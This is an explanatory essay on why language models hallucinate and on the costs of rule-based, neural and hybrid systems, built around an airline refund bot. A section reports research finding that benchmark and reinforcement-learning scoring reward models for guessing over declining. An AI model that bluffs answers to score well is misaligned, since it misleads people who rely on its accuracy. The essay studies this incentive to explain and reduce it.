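Kalai and Vempala's main theorem does give a rate. It concerns arbitrary facts, which nobody could work out from a rule or pattern, such as what a particular person had for lunch last Tuesday. They assume conditions that favour the model: the training text contains no falsehoods, the world doesn't change, and each document states at most one such fact. They also assume that false possibilities greatly outnumber true ones and that, after training, all unseen statements are equally likely to be true.

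The crucial assumption is that the model is calibrated. In the previous section, this word described a model's reports of its own confidence. Here it means that statements the model generates with a certain probability appear in real text, on average, with the same probability. Pretraining pushes a model towards this because it trains the model solely to match the text.

Suppose the training text contains ten statements of people's birthdays. Four give Einstein's, three give Marie Curie's, and the other three each give the birthday of a different private person. So 30% of the statements appear exactly once. By an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing, this is roughly the chance that the next birthday statement in real text will be about someone new. A calibrated model therefore has to produce statements about new people roughly 30% of the time. It has no information about their birthdays,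 so it will pick the right date about once in 365 attempts.

Kalai and Vempala turn this into a bound that holds with a probability of at least 99%, where $n$ is the number of training documents:

$$\text{hallucination rate} \;\ge\; \text{share seen once} - \text{miscalibration} - \frac{300\,|\text{facts}|}{|\text{possible hallucinations}|} - \frac{7}{\sqrt{n}}$$

With ten documents the last term is greater than 2, so the bound guarantees nothing and the example only illustrates the idea. Even with unlimited text, the bound is weak for birthdays because each person has one true birthday and 364 false ones, which makes the third term 0.82. It works better for facts with far more wrong alternatives, such as who ate what, where and when.

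Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, proved a version that does work for birthdays and that lets the model answer "I don't know":

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; \text{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

Here $\text{err}$ is the share of the model's answers that are false, $\text{sr}$ is the share of training examples whose question appears only once, $|E_c|$ is the number of wrong answers to question $c$, $N$ is the number of training examples and $\delta$ measures miscalibration. If 20 million of 100 million birthday statements are each the only one about a given person, $\text{sr}$ is 0.20. The two middle terms are about 0.005 and 0.015, so a perfectly calibrated model would give a false birthday at least 18% of the time.

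The bound covers a narrow class of facts. Einstein's birthday appears so often in training data that models seldom get it wrong. Citations of published articles also usually appear many times, so Kalai and Vempala see no statistical need for models to invent them. Models have notoriously done so anyway, and Kalai and Vempala suggest other causes, such as a model's limited capacity. The bound also excludes arithmetic, which follows rules that a model can learn.

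They also find no clear statistical reason for a model to make false statements about a document it has been given, because someone could check the reply against the document and discard it if it was wrong. This applies to the airline, because its bot can read the reservation record and the airline can compare the reply with that record. A model that relied only on its training would have to guess whether a particular passenger bought a flexible fare, since that is an arbitrary fact.

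### The database and the calculator

Kalai and colleagues derive their results from a more general link between generating statements and judging them. Imagine a quiz in which half the statements are true ones drawn from the training distribution and half are random picks from $E$, the set of plausible falsehoods. The model accepts a statement if it gives it a probability above $1/|E|$. If it gets a share $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ of the quiz wrong ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"), and $V$ is the set of valid statements, then

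$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Each falsehood that the model accepts has a probability above $1/|E|$, so a model that accepts 10% of the falsehoods must produce falsehoods at least 10% of the time. True statements that the model rejects cause errors less directly. They make up some share of real text, and if the model is calibrated, statements it rejects must make up about the same share of its output. The true ones among them have very little probability, so most of that output is false. The factor of 2 arises because true and false statements each make up half of the quiz.

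This proof does not depend on neural networks or on predicting one word at a time. Some of the errors it covers come from facts that nobody could infer, and others come from a weak model. For example, in ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK". DeepSeek-R1, which reasons step by step before answering, spelled out the word and found one.

The inequality still allows a model that never errs if $\delta$ is large, meaning that the model is badly calibrated. Kalai and colleagues describe such a system. It answers certain questions, such as what the symbol for gold is, from a database and uses a calculator for sums such as "3+8". It replies "I don't know" to everything else, so it never hallucinates. They conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, the networks produced by pretraining. Later training can make calibration worse. In OpenAI's published plots,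 GPT-4 was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

That system makes no errors because somebody has checked the database and the system accepts only questions it already has an answer for. It could not help a passenger who asks "can I get out of this?" Kalai and colleagues cite theoretical work on the same trade-off, which shows that for broad classes of languages, a model that generalises beyond its training data will either produce some invalid text or fail to produce the full range of valid text. An operator can therefore eliminate hallucinations by giving up coverage, as the airline's referral bot does in the extreme case.

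The titles of these papers seem to contradict each other largely because the papers define hallucination differently. Xu and colleagues count any output other than $f(s)$ as a hallucination, which usually includes "I don't know", although they grant that a model which never answers never hallucinates. Kalai and colleagues always treat "I don't know" as valid. The second definition is closer to what matters for a business, since a passenger loses a few minutes when the bot passes them to a person, but a false promise may cost them hundreds of dollars.

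### Unfamiliar cases

Marcus makes an empirical claim, so a theoretical counterexample doesn't answer it. He set out his criticisms in *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018). Tsimenidis took them up sympathetically in *Limitations of Deep Neural Networks* (2020), warning that sudden success might have blinded researchers to the method's pitfalls. Marcus restated the case for a general audience in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (Nautilus, 2022).

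He argued there that deep learning is very good at interpolating between examples it has already seen but often makes mistakes on anything new. A Tesla in self-driving mode failed to recognise a person holding up a stop sign in the middle of a road, and the driver had to take over. An image classifier labelled an apple an iPod because someone had put a piece of paper marked "iPod" in front of the fruit. When Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis told GPT-3 about a thirsty person who had added a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice, the model continued the story with "drink it. You are now dead."

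He contrasted this with algebra. If $x = y + 2$, a program can find $x$ for any value of $y$, including values it has not processed before. He also cited a 2021 competition to play NetHack, a game that generates a new dungeon each time, in which a purely symbolic system beat the best deep learning entry by a score of 3 to 1.

Deep learning researchers have given two main replies. The first is that rule-like behaviour doesn't require rules. In the 1980s, advocates of neural networks argued that a network without any grammatical rules could explain why children say "goed" instead of "went", an error that looks like a misapplied rule. Marcus's dissertation work suggested otherwise. The second reply is that the failures occur because the networks are too small and have too little training data. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI reported that language models improved predictably with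 size and training data. That year Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, said that "deep learning is going to be able to do everything".

Marcus answered that better word prediction is not the same as comprehension and that the trend might not last. He suggested in 2022 that deep learning was perhaps already reaching diminishing returns, with larger models faltering on reasoning, common sense and truthfulness.

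That forecast was wrong about reasoning. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) records a gain of 30 percentage points in one year on Humanity's Last Exam, a test designed to be hard for AI. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and the model has helped to solve long-open mathematical problems.

His argument about novelty is also weaker than it was. ARC-AGI-3 places a system in unfamiliar environments, as NetHack does with its new dungeons, and GPT-6 Astra scores 99.9% on it. It is hard to see how a system could do that just by interpolating between stored examples. Marcus's supporters could reply that a new puzzle in a test is still less unpredictable than a stranger with a stop sign in the road, and that chatbots now use calculators and run programs, which is a form of the symbol manipulation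 he asked for. Both points are fair, but the second is about how to build a good system and no longer supports the view that neural networks have hit a wall.

Marcus's critics made bad forecasts too. In 2016 Hinton advised people to stop training radiologists because he expected deep learning to do better than them "within five years". In 2022 Marcus wrote that no radiologist had lost a job to it.

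Few people would dispute the weaker claim that learned systems make more errors on inputs that differ from their training data. Kalai and colleagues list this mismatch among the causes of false statements. In their example, a model can wrongly answer whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier if it has rarely seen the question put that way.

Rule-based systems also have trouble with unfamiliar cases, but mainly when interpreting messages. Like Marcus's algebra, the airline's 24-hour rule works for values nobody has tried before, so it covers any booking time. But a program first has to recognise the message as a refund request, and language models do this much better than keyword scripts.

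Marcus's remark about truthfulness has held up best. Some of the most capable models of 2025 and 2026 were also among the most likely to make up an answer.

### Why models guess

Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. The once-seen-facts theorem explains why a base model would do this, but developers train models further after pretraining, partly to stop such behaviour.

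The researchers' explanation is that models, like students, learn to do well in exams. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A random guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point, while "I don't know" has no chance. Under such scoring, declining to answer is never the best choice, whatever the model believes about the right answer. If two models know the same things, one that always guesses scores higher than one that admits when it is unsure.

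Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined scored answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for declining to answer. The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but its grading scale might still score "I don't know" lower than a flawed answer. The same incentive to guess can arise in training, since reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers rewards a lucky guess as much as a correct solution. In customer service, the pass^k metric gives an agent no credit for a sensible hand-over unless the answer key calls for one.

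Their remedy is to state a confidence target $t$ in each question and to deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer, with one point for a right answer and none for declining. A model with a probability $p$ of being right can then expect

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

points from answering, which is positive only when $p$ is greater than $t$. With a target of 50%, a wrong answer costs 1 point. A model that is 80% sure expects 0.6 points and should answer. With a target of 90%, a wrong answer costs 9 points, the same model expects to lose a point, and it should decline. Some school examinations have long worked this way, including earlier versions of the American SAT.

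Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks to use this scoring. They expect separate hallucination tests to have little effect while the scores that developers compete on still reward guessing. The observation about scoring is simple mathematics and can't really be disputed. It is less certain how much of the guessing this explains, because developers choose their own training rewards and don't have to copy the benchmarks.

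### How often current models guess

The companies' models now differ enormously in this respect. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests factual recall in business, law, health, science, the humanities and software engineering. It defines a model's hallucination rate as

$$\frac{\text{wrong answers}}{\text{wrong answers} + \text{partial answers} + \text{questions declined}}$$

This is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model failed to answer correctly. In autumn 2026 the rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. Artificial Analysis put it at 59% in November for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra running at maximum effort.

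The 59% rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model did not answer correctly, not among all the questions. If GPT-6.2 Astra answered 65% of the questions correctly, the wrong answers would be 59% of the remaining 35%, or about 21% of the total. The share of false answers should be lower in ordinary use, because the test uses difficult questions and its makers removed those that had become too easy when they revised it in October 2026.

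Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Simple arithmetic on its figures then gives a fuller picture of two leading models, which can be compared with the airline's referral bot:

| | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | about 58.5% | about 4.5% | about 37% | 11% | 54 |
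| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | about 22% | about 10% | about 69% | 46 |
| Referral bot | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0 |

Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy of any model on the test, yet it gave almost five times as many wrong answers as Gemini 4 Carbon. A user who can easily check the answers might prefer Claude Fable 5.1 because it gets more of them right, but an airline whose passengers can't check them would do better with Gemini 4 Carbon.

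A low hallucination rate doesn't show that a model knows much. According to Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model with about a billion weights, had the lowest rate in the test in September 2026, at 1%. It achieved this by declining nearly every question it couldn't answer correctly.

The rates have also changed quickly. The DeepLearning.AI article *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro boast best-in-class multimodal reasoning* put Gemini 3 Pro at 88%. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reported a rate 38 points lower for that model's successor. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that OpenAI's rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra with no loss of accuracy. October's revision of the test makes comparisons with the newest models inexact, but it can't account for a fall from 88% to 4%.

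Such differences between models of the same general kind would be unexpected if guessing were built into neural networks. They fit the view that training and scoring determine how readily a model guesses, though the companies haven't published enough about their methods to prove it. Scoring has also started to change. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives accuracy on this test a weight of 10% in the company's main index and avoidance of hallucination a weight of 5%. With those weights, a model that gets 60% of the questions right and seldom guesses gains from a guess only if the guess is at least 56% likely to be right.

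Even Gemini 4 Argon sometimes guesses wrongly, so these figures don't show that the rate can reach zero. They also come from general-knowledge questions, and a model that declines obscure questions about law may still misread "last night" in a passenger's message without detecting that it might be wrong.

### Zero errors as a standard

Nobody expects zero errors from the alternatives to neural systems, which are people and rule-based systems. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 very hard science questions, experts with doctorates get 65% right, and skilled people from other fields get 34%, even with access to the web. τ-bench is closer to the airline's business, and nearly half of its airline tasks contained errors, although the people writing them had the policy in front of them and time to check their work. Rule-based systems repeat the mistakes people make when writing the rules.

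A more useful standard compares the cost of an error with the cost of declining to answer. Suppose each correct answer from the bot saves the airline $4 of staff time. If a false answer about the size of a cabin bag costs $4 in complaints, the bot should answer whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right. If a false promise of a refund costs $36 on average, the bot should answer only when it is more than 90% likely to be right. This is Kalai and colleagues' confidence target with the penalty in dollars. It works only if the bot's confidence is informative, and many models' confidence is only partly so.

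The same reasoning applies to a clerk or a script, so "never fully reliable" is an argument against neural systems only where something more reliable is available at a reasonable price. A short program makes no errors in the refund decision if it has the right request, a correct rule and an accurate booking record, so the airline has no reason to accept even a 1% error rate from a model at that step. But most of what an airline's staff know is much harder to write down than a two-sentence refund rule.

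## What it costs to write knowledge down and keep it current

The second premise of the argument for hybrids is that hand-built knowledge is expensive to write and keep up to date, though some of it is cheap. In the 1980s the chemical company Du Pont had about seventy expert systems in routine use. A typical one took one person a month to build and saved $100,000 a year, and a Du Pont executive put the average return at seven times the cost. The figures come from Du Pont itself, a satisfied user, but they are plausible for small programs that each do one narrow job.

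Cyc, an attempt to write down human common sense, is at the other extreme. It took about $200 million and 40 years and never reached its goal. Most of the difference comes from how much knowledge a system has to cover and how often that knowledge changes.

### What experts leave out

Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist and leading advocate of expert systems, thought the main obstacle to building them was getting knowledge out of specialists and into a program, a difficulty that became known as the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. Usually a developer, called a knowledge engineer, interviewed an expert, wrote rules and showed the expert what the program did with them. *AI memories*, a retrospective by someone who worked with the companies selling expert systems in the 1980s, attributes the industry's failure partly to its assumption that the rules already existed in experts' heads.

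John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University ran into this problem when he built R1, a program for the computer manufacturer Digital Equipment Corporation, which later renamed it XCON. Customers could choose from about 400 components for Digital's VAX-11/780 computer, so most of the machines Digital sold were one of a kind. Technical editors at the company had to check each order for missing or incompatible parts and work out where everything went in the cabinets. Digital had tried to automate this job with ordinary programs and failed.

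Much of what the editors knew was not written down. They could reliably describe the stages of the job and their order. They also knew many details about particular half-finished configurations, but they tended to recall these only when looking at a faulty one. In *The Formative Years*, McDermott describes using the program's mistakes to draw these details out. He gave the program real orders and showed the results to the experts. Each objection led to one rule that corrected the fault and several more for related situations that came to the expert's mind.

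The program's rules were detailed from the start. McDermott wrote the first version from two manuals and an engineer's explanations, and one of its rules has eight conditions. Under that rule, the program checks for panel space if it is placing a certain type of module, has data on how many slots the module needs, has found enough free slots, and meets the rule's other conditions.

The experts also couldn't tell when they had given McDermott all the relevant knowledge. They assured him that he had it for two parts of the job, so he wrote ordinary code for those parts instead of rules. They were wrong, and he later replaced the code with about 25 rules.

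An airline would probably have the same trouble with its refund desk. A clerk could recite the two-sentence policy at once. But until a passenger turned up with a booking that the airline itself had changed, the clerk might not mention that such a change restarts the 24 hours.

### MYCIN's evaluation

Experts sometimes disagree, which leaves no single set of rules to extract. The best-known test of MYCIN, the program that recommended antibiotics, shows how much they can disagree. Yu and colleagues (1979) collected ten treatment recommendations for each of ten patients with meningitis. One came from MYCIN, five from specialists on Stanford's faculty, and one each from an infectious diseases fellow, a resident and a medical student. The tenth was the treatment the patient had actually received. Eight specialists from other institutions then judged the recommendations without knowing which came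 from a computer.

The judges found 65% of MYCIN's recommendations acceptable. The five faculty members scored between 42.5% and 62.5%, and the student scored 30%. MYCIN's lead over the best faculty member was two judgements out of 80, so it means little, but with roughly 500 rules the program clearly performed at the level of specialists. The judges still rejected about a third of the recommendations from even MYCIN, the top scorer. A program that encodes one group's judgement will look wrong to some experts however carefully its developers write the rules.

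Work on MYCIN began in 1972, but it never entered routine use, for reasons other than the quality of its advice. A physician had to type answers to about fifty questions. Some of the answers were already in the patient's records, but MYCIN ran on a research computer that wasn't connected to them. It covered only a few kinds of infection, so the physician had to know beforehand that the patient had one of them. A hospital would also have needed someone to revise the rules as new drugs appeared and bacteria became resistant to old ones.

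In *Maintaining an Expert System for the Hubble Space Telescope Ground Support* (1987), Lindenmayer, Vick and Rosenthal described their program, which turned astronomers' proposals into the parameters needed to schedule the telescope. They called it one of very few rule-based expert systems that had ever gone into operation.

### Twelve people to maintain XCON

XCON did go into operation, and it took little work to build. McDermott's prototype had about 250 rules and took three person-months. Judging from its mistakes, he guessed that it had about half the knowledge it needed. Five months later it had about 750 rules. Handling unusual orders had required twice as many rules as the basic task.

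In late 1979 six experts checked the program's work on 50 orders. They spent eight hours on the first order, two on the second and about one on each of the others. They found 12 mistakes, ten of them in finer details than the human editors worked out. By then the program had taken less than one person-year to develop.

The program did much worse in daily use. From May to December 1980, Digital's factories filed problem reports on about 40% of the orders. The causes fell fairly evenly into five groups: wrong component data, wrong rules, missing rules, mistakes in the order as typed in, and reports where nothing was wrong. The first three were faults in the program or its data, and they affected roughly a quarter of all orders. People at Digital had expected the program to get at least 90% right. McDermott attributed the shortfall to the program having so far processed only a tiny fraction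 of the possible orders.

Digital set up a group of 12 people to run the program. Five maintained the rules, three collected data on components, three worked on how other departments used the program, and one managed the group. Polit, in *R1 And Beyond*, an account by a Digital employee, reports that the group needed about a year and a great deal of help from Carnegie Mellon before it could take over. Digital later gave new maintainers a 14-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship. Polit thought that maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system, and XCON's rules did keep multiplying:

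| Date | Rules | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | about 250 | prototype |
| September 1979 | about 750 | after five months of corrections |
| June 1980 | about 500 | after a complete rewrite |
| December 1980 | about 850 | in use at all Digital's US assembly plants |
| November 1983 | about 3,300 | covering every Digital system sold in volume |
| 1987 | 6,200 | about half the rules changing each year |

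KubeDojo's *The Rule-Based Fortune*, a history of the project, gives the figure for 1983 and reports that by then the program also needed 5,500 component descriptions. The fall in 1980 came when McDermott and three colleagues spent four person-months rewriting the program, partly because a new version of the rule language had become available. They found that about 150 rules were redundant or needlessly specific and another 100 did nothing useful.

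The last row comes from *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987). If half of 6,200 rules change in a year, maintainers change about 12 every working day. Soloway and colleagues considered XCON's performance satisfactory but wrote that the program was becoming harder to change. Digital therefore developed a new rule language, RIME, and began writing a successor in it.

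People who worked on XCON disagreed about how easy it was to add rules. McDermott reported that his team had added new capabilities while changing almost none of the existing rules. An engineer who helped bring the program into Digital recalled, in a comment on *AI memories*, that new rules regularly caused endless loops and that finding each cause took hours. The developers eventually added a counter that forced the rules to run in a fixed order, although a main selling point of such systems was that the program would choose the right rule itself. This is one person's recollection of events decades earlier, but it is consistent with Digital's decision to replace the rule language.

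XCON still seems to have been a good investment. Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, a teaching page, says that by 1986 XCON had processed 80,000 orders with 95–98% accuracy and was saving an estimated $25 million a year. A course text from the University of Auckland puts Digital's claimed savings at about $40 million a year, against a cost of "many millions" over the program's life. Neither source explains how the savings were calculated. But even if Digital had employed 100 people on XCON at $100,000 each, the annual bill of $10 million would have been well below the lower savings estimate.

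Heavy maintenance is also normal for software of any kind. In a large survey of American businesses in 1981, maintenance took up half of all programming and analysis effort. XCON was expensive because Digital kept changing its products. An ordinary program for the same job would have needed constant changes too, if anyone had managed to write one.

### Cyc and common sense

Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist, started Cyc in 1984. His earlier programs, which made discoveries by applying rules of thumb, did well at first but then stopped making progress. This convinced him that a program needed broad common sense before it could learn much on its own.

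People don't need expertise to have this kind of knowledge, yet it is as hard to collect as the technical editors' knowledge was. Lenat (1995) reports that his team wrote down, for example, that people eat only when they are awake, that a person's nose is normally visible but the heart is not, and that half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter, while half a table is not a table. Textbooks and encyclopedias, even those for children, almost never contain such statements, because their authors assume that readers know them. So Lenat's staff had to think of them and write each one in formal logic.

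Lenat's team planned to write facts into Cyc by hand only at first. According to Yuxi Liu's essay *Obituary for Cyc* (2025), Lenat called this initial store of facts a "knowledge pump". Once the team had built it, Cyc was supposed to learn the rest by reading ordinary text and running scientific experiments.

In 1986 Lenat estimated that building Cyc would take at least 250,000 rules and 1,000 person-years, and probably twice as much. Cyc had about a million rules and assertions in 1994 and about 24.5 million in 2017. Liu, in *Cyc*, puts the final totals at 30 million rules, $200 million and 2,000 person-years. Lenat's higher estimate was thus about right for labour, but Cyc ended up with more than 50 times as many rules as he had estimated, and it still could not learn the rest by reading.

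On these figures, each rule cost less than $7, so the expense came from the number of rules. XCON's developers could at least check their program against a finished list of Digital's products, but no such list exists for common sense.

Cyc did find some commercial uses. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes how it flagged a possible case of insider dealing. Cyc inferred that two people knew each other because an organisational chart showed they had sat next to each other several years earlier, which is the sort of everyday inference Lenat wanted. But for each new customer, the company selling Cyc still interviewed the customer's experts and went through its documents, so 30 years of encoding common sense had not removed the bottleneck of collecting specialist knowledge.

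Liu concludes that Cyc failed and that there is still no evidence that it has general intelligence. He also criticises the secrecy of Cycorp, Lenat's company, which left outsiders with little to examine. Stephen Wolfram, a mathematician and software developer, is kinder in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World* (2023). He calls Cyc "a magnificent experiment", though he says he never managed to use it.

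Because of the secrecy, we can't tell how useful Cyc was to its customers. But secrecy doesn't explain the lack of evidence for the larger claim of general intelligence, since a company that had achieved it would have had every reason to demonstrate it. Cyc's history is less relevant to an airline, which doesn't need a program that knows about everyday objects to decide on a refund.

### How a two-sentence policy grows

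The airline's own rule can also become a lot of work to write and keep current. It currently depends on three yes-or-no questions: whether the passenger booked within the last 24 hours, whether the fare is flexible, and whether the airline cancelled the flight. The answers can combine in eight ways.

Suppose the airline starts selling tickets for two partner airlines, each with its own refund terms. It also begins to accept vouchers, so a passenger may have paid by card, voucher or both. A new law then requires airlines to refund cancelled flights in money, even if the passenger paid with a voucher. The law applies to tickets bought on or after 1 March.

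| Change | Possibilities | Combinations to test |
|---|---|---|
| Original rule | 2 × 2 × 2 | 8 |
| Two partner airlines | × 3 | 24 |
| Vouchers | × 3 | 72 |
| New law | × 2 | 144 |

The written policy might grow from two sentences to eight, while the number of combinations grows 18-fold. A computer can run 144 tests in an instant, but a person first has to decide the right result for each. One test might cover a passenger who bought a partner's ticket in February, partly with a voucher, for a flight the partner has now cancelled. The airline's lawyers may have to decide the right result, and they may have to ask the partner.

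A good programmer would split the problem in two. Whether the airline owes a refund depends on the three original questions and on which airline's ticket it is, which makes 24 combinations. The form of the refund depends on how the passenger paid, whether the flight was cancelled and when the passenger bought the ticket, which makes 12. That leaves 36 cases to test instead of 144. McDermott did something similar when he grouped XCON's rules by subtask, so that he could assume certain things in each rule.

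The split works only if the two parts are independent. If one partner refuses to honour the airline's vouchers, the form of the refund also depends on whose ticket it is, and all 36 tests could pass while the program offers refunds that nobody has agreed to pay. Someone has to know the business well enough to notice the exception.

The chance of such interactions rises quickly with the number of rules. A set of 250 rules contains about 31,000 pairs, and XCON's 6,200 rules contained more than 19 million. The rules in the vast majority of pairs don't affect each other, but a maintainer who changes a rule has to know which others it affects.

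The airline also has to update its program whenever legislators change the law, even if its own policies stay the same. A program that diagnoses faults in a machine, by contrast, can stay the same for as long as the machine does. The airline can't delete the old voucher rule on 1 March, because people will still be travelling on tickets they bought in February. It must keep and test both versions of the rule until no one can make a claim under the old one.

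### The bill for a neural system

An airline that gives its policy to a language model as plain text avoids much of this programming. When the law changes, an employee rewrites a paragraph. This approach still has several costs, which are missing from the second premise.

Training is the largest cost. Stanford's AI Index for 2025 estimated that the computing alone for Llama 3.1 405B cost about $170 million, close to what Cyc cost over four decades. The airline pays little of this, because Meta released the model's weights for free and other companies spread their training costs over millions of customers. Cyc's owners could have spread their costs the same way if Cyc had worked well enough to attract millions of customers.

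The airline does have to pay for testing the model on its own policy. This brings back the knowledge acquisition bottleneck, because a test needs an answer key and somebody still has to decide the right result for each of the 144 combinations. The faulty answer keys in τ-bench show how easily people get this wrong.

Unlike a refund rule, a learned model also has to be tested for consistency and for robustness to rewording. If the airline tries 144 combinations in ten wordings each and runs each wording eight times, it needs 11,520 conversations. A program can check many of the results. A rule in a program stays the same until someone edits it, but the airline should repeat the model's tests whenever its supplier replaces the model.

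Monitoring and errors add to the cost every year. Suppose the bot handles 100,000 refund requests a year and staff review 2% of them at $4 each, which costs $8,000. If 1% of its replies contain a false promise that costs $36 on average, the errors cost another $36,000. These numbers are invented, and the airline might find the total of $44,000 acceptable. But that would pay for several weeks of a programmer's time, and writing this refund rule would take much less.

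For the rest of the conversation, though, the developers of a scripted system would have to keep adding wordings that a language model already handles. The same airline could therefore find that rules are cheaper for deciding the refund and a neural system is much cheaper for understanding the passenger.

### When language models write the rules

Language models can also write code, so rules may now take little work to write. An airline could give a model its policy document and ask for a program that applies it.

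In 2025, researchers at Georgetown University tried using models to turn the eligibility policies of American public benefit programmes, such as food assistance, into code. They found that models could help extract rules from the documents and draft the code, but that people who knew the policies had to guide and check the work.

Bayless and colleagues (2025), at Amazon, used models to translate written policies into formal logic, with a person guiding the translation if necessary, and then used the logic to check statements in ordinary language. They reported a soundness of more than 99%, meaning the system almost never approved a statement that didn't follow from the policy. Soundness doesn't measure how many correct statements the system fails to approve. It also can't show whether the policy covers every case, because the logic can only be as complete as the document.

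The clearest sign of falling costs comes from ordinary software. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Jarred Sumner used a Claude model to move Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs, to the programming language Rust. Sumner created Bun and now works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes Claude, so he has an interest in reporting success, but he also published the details of what went wrong.

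The old version had 535,496 lines of Zig code. Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express typical Zig code in Rust, the new language, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide. At peak, about 64 copies of Claude worked at once. For each piece of code, one copy wrote the Rust version and at least two others looked for reasons it was wrong. These reviewers were given only the new code and none of the first copy's reasoning. When something went wrong repeatedly, Sumner usually changed the instructions instead of correcting the code by hand.

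The new version passed all of Bun's tests after 11 days. At Anthropic's public prices, the work would have cost about $165,000, or roughly 31 cents per line of the original. Sumner estimated that three engineers who already knew the program well would have needed about a year, and said Bun would never have spared them for it.

The rewrite introduced 19 known faults, all of which Sumner's team has since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, the original program performed a necessary step inside a check that always ran. Rust leaves checks of that kind out of the finished product, so the new program skipped the step, and the fault showed only in how the program behaved.

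At these prices, typing rules is no longer a serious expense. A model could probably have written XCON's 6,200 rules in a day if someone had specified what they should be. Sumner's models had such a specification, in effect, because the old program already determined what the new one had to do in every situation. They also had about 60,000 tests, containing more than a million individual checks, which Bun's developers had written over several years and which didn't depend on the programming language. An airline that wants to turn its refund policy into a program has neither an old program to copy nor a set of tests.

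People can be wrong about what a program should do even when its rules are right, as happened with XCON. When a customer's order lacked a necessary part, the program added it. This was one of the main reasons Digital wanted the program, and the experts had approved the results. But in July 1980 a factory manager complained about the added parts. About 20% of orders arrived incomplete, and the factory would assemble what it could, then ask the customer whether to add the missing parts or ship the leftover parts as spares. The technicians couldn't use XCON's diagrams for these orders because they showed a complete machine that the customer had not yet agreed to buy.

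The complaint shocked McDermott, but he and two people at Digital solved the problem with less than a month of work. They had the program configure each incomplete order a second time, leaving out the parts that lacked something. Finding out what the factory actually did was harder, and took half a year of daily use and a manager who was willing to complain. A language model working from Digital's configuration manuals would presumably have written the same unhelpful rule in less time.

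A model could also go through the airline's 144 combinations, find those for which the policy gives no clear answer, and suggest questions for the lawyers and partner airlines. That might save days of meetings. Someone at the airline would still have to choose the answers, because those answers determine which passengers get refunds and who pays for them.

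## Hybrids in which rules decide and a neural network interprets

Suppose the airline has decided how to handle refunds for every combination of circumstances, and a programmer has turned those decisions into a correct program. The program still can't interpret a customer's message such as "can I get out of this?", so the airline connects it to a neural network that can.

People use the word "hybrid" for many ways of connecting a neural network to hand-built logic. A useful way to sort them is by which part makes the final decision about what the system says or does. In some hybrids, the network works out what the customer wants and a hand-built program decides what happens. In others, the network chooses the reply or action, and hand-built parts such as guardrails only limit or check its choice. The difference matters when the parts disagree. If the network's output favours a refund on compassionate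 grounds but a rule forbids it, a system in which the rule makes the final decision will not give the passenger a refund.

The computer scientist Henry Kautz proposed a better-known classification in a 2020 lecture, with six types of neuro-symbolic system. In one type, a symbolic program calls a network as a subroutine, as the Go program AlphaGo does when its search uses a network to evaluate a position. In another, a network turns raw input into symbols that a reasoning program then processes, which describes most of the systems below. Kautz's other types include networks trained on the output of symbolic programs, networks that call a reasoning program while running, and ordinary language models, because they take in words and produce words. The types describe how the parts are connected but not which part determines the final answer, since a network that calls a calculator may still give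 a different answer from the calculator's.

### Intents and slots

Early voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa made one hybrid design familiar to millions of people. A learned classifier identifies the user's intent, or what the user wants, and fills slots like those in GUS's frames, and a scripted program does the rest. In *Task-Oriented Dialogue with In-Context Learning*, Bocklisch, Werkmeister and colleagues (2024) give the example "I need a taxi to the station", which has the intent `book_taxi` and the destination "station". They list Rasa (their own company's software), Google's Dialogflow, Microsoft's LUIS and IBM's Watson as tools that worked this way.

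*Just ASK* (Kumar, Tucker and colleagues, 2017) describes how Amazon let outside developers add abilities, called skills, to Alexa. By November 2017 there were more than 25,000 skills. A developer lists the skill's intents and slots, which Kumar and colleagues compare to functions and their parameters, and writes sample sentences for each intent. A horoscope skill, for example, might have the intent `GetHoroscope` with a slot for the date. When somebody speaks to the skill, Alexa converts the speech to text, chooses the intent, fills the slots and sends the result to the developer's program, which sends back the words for Alexa to speak.

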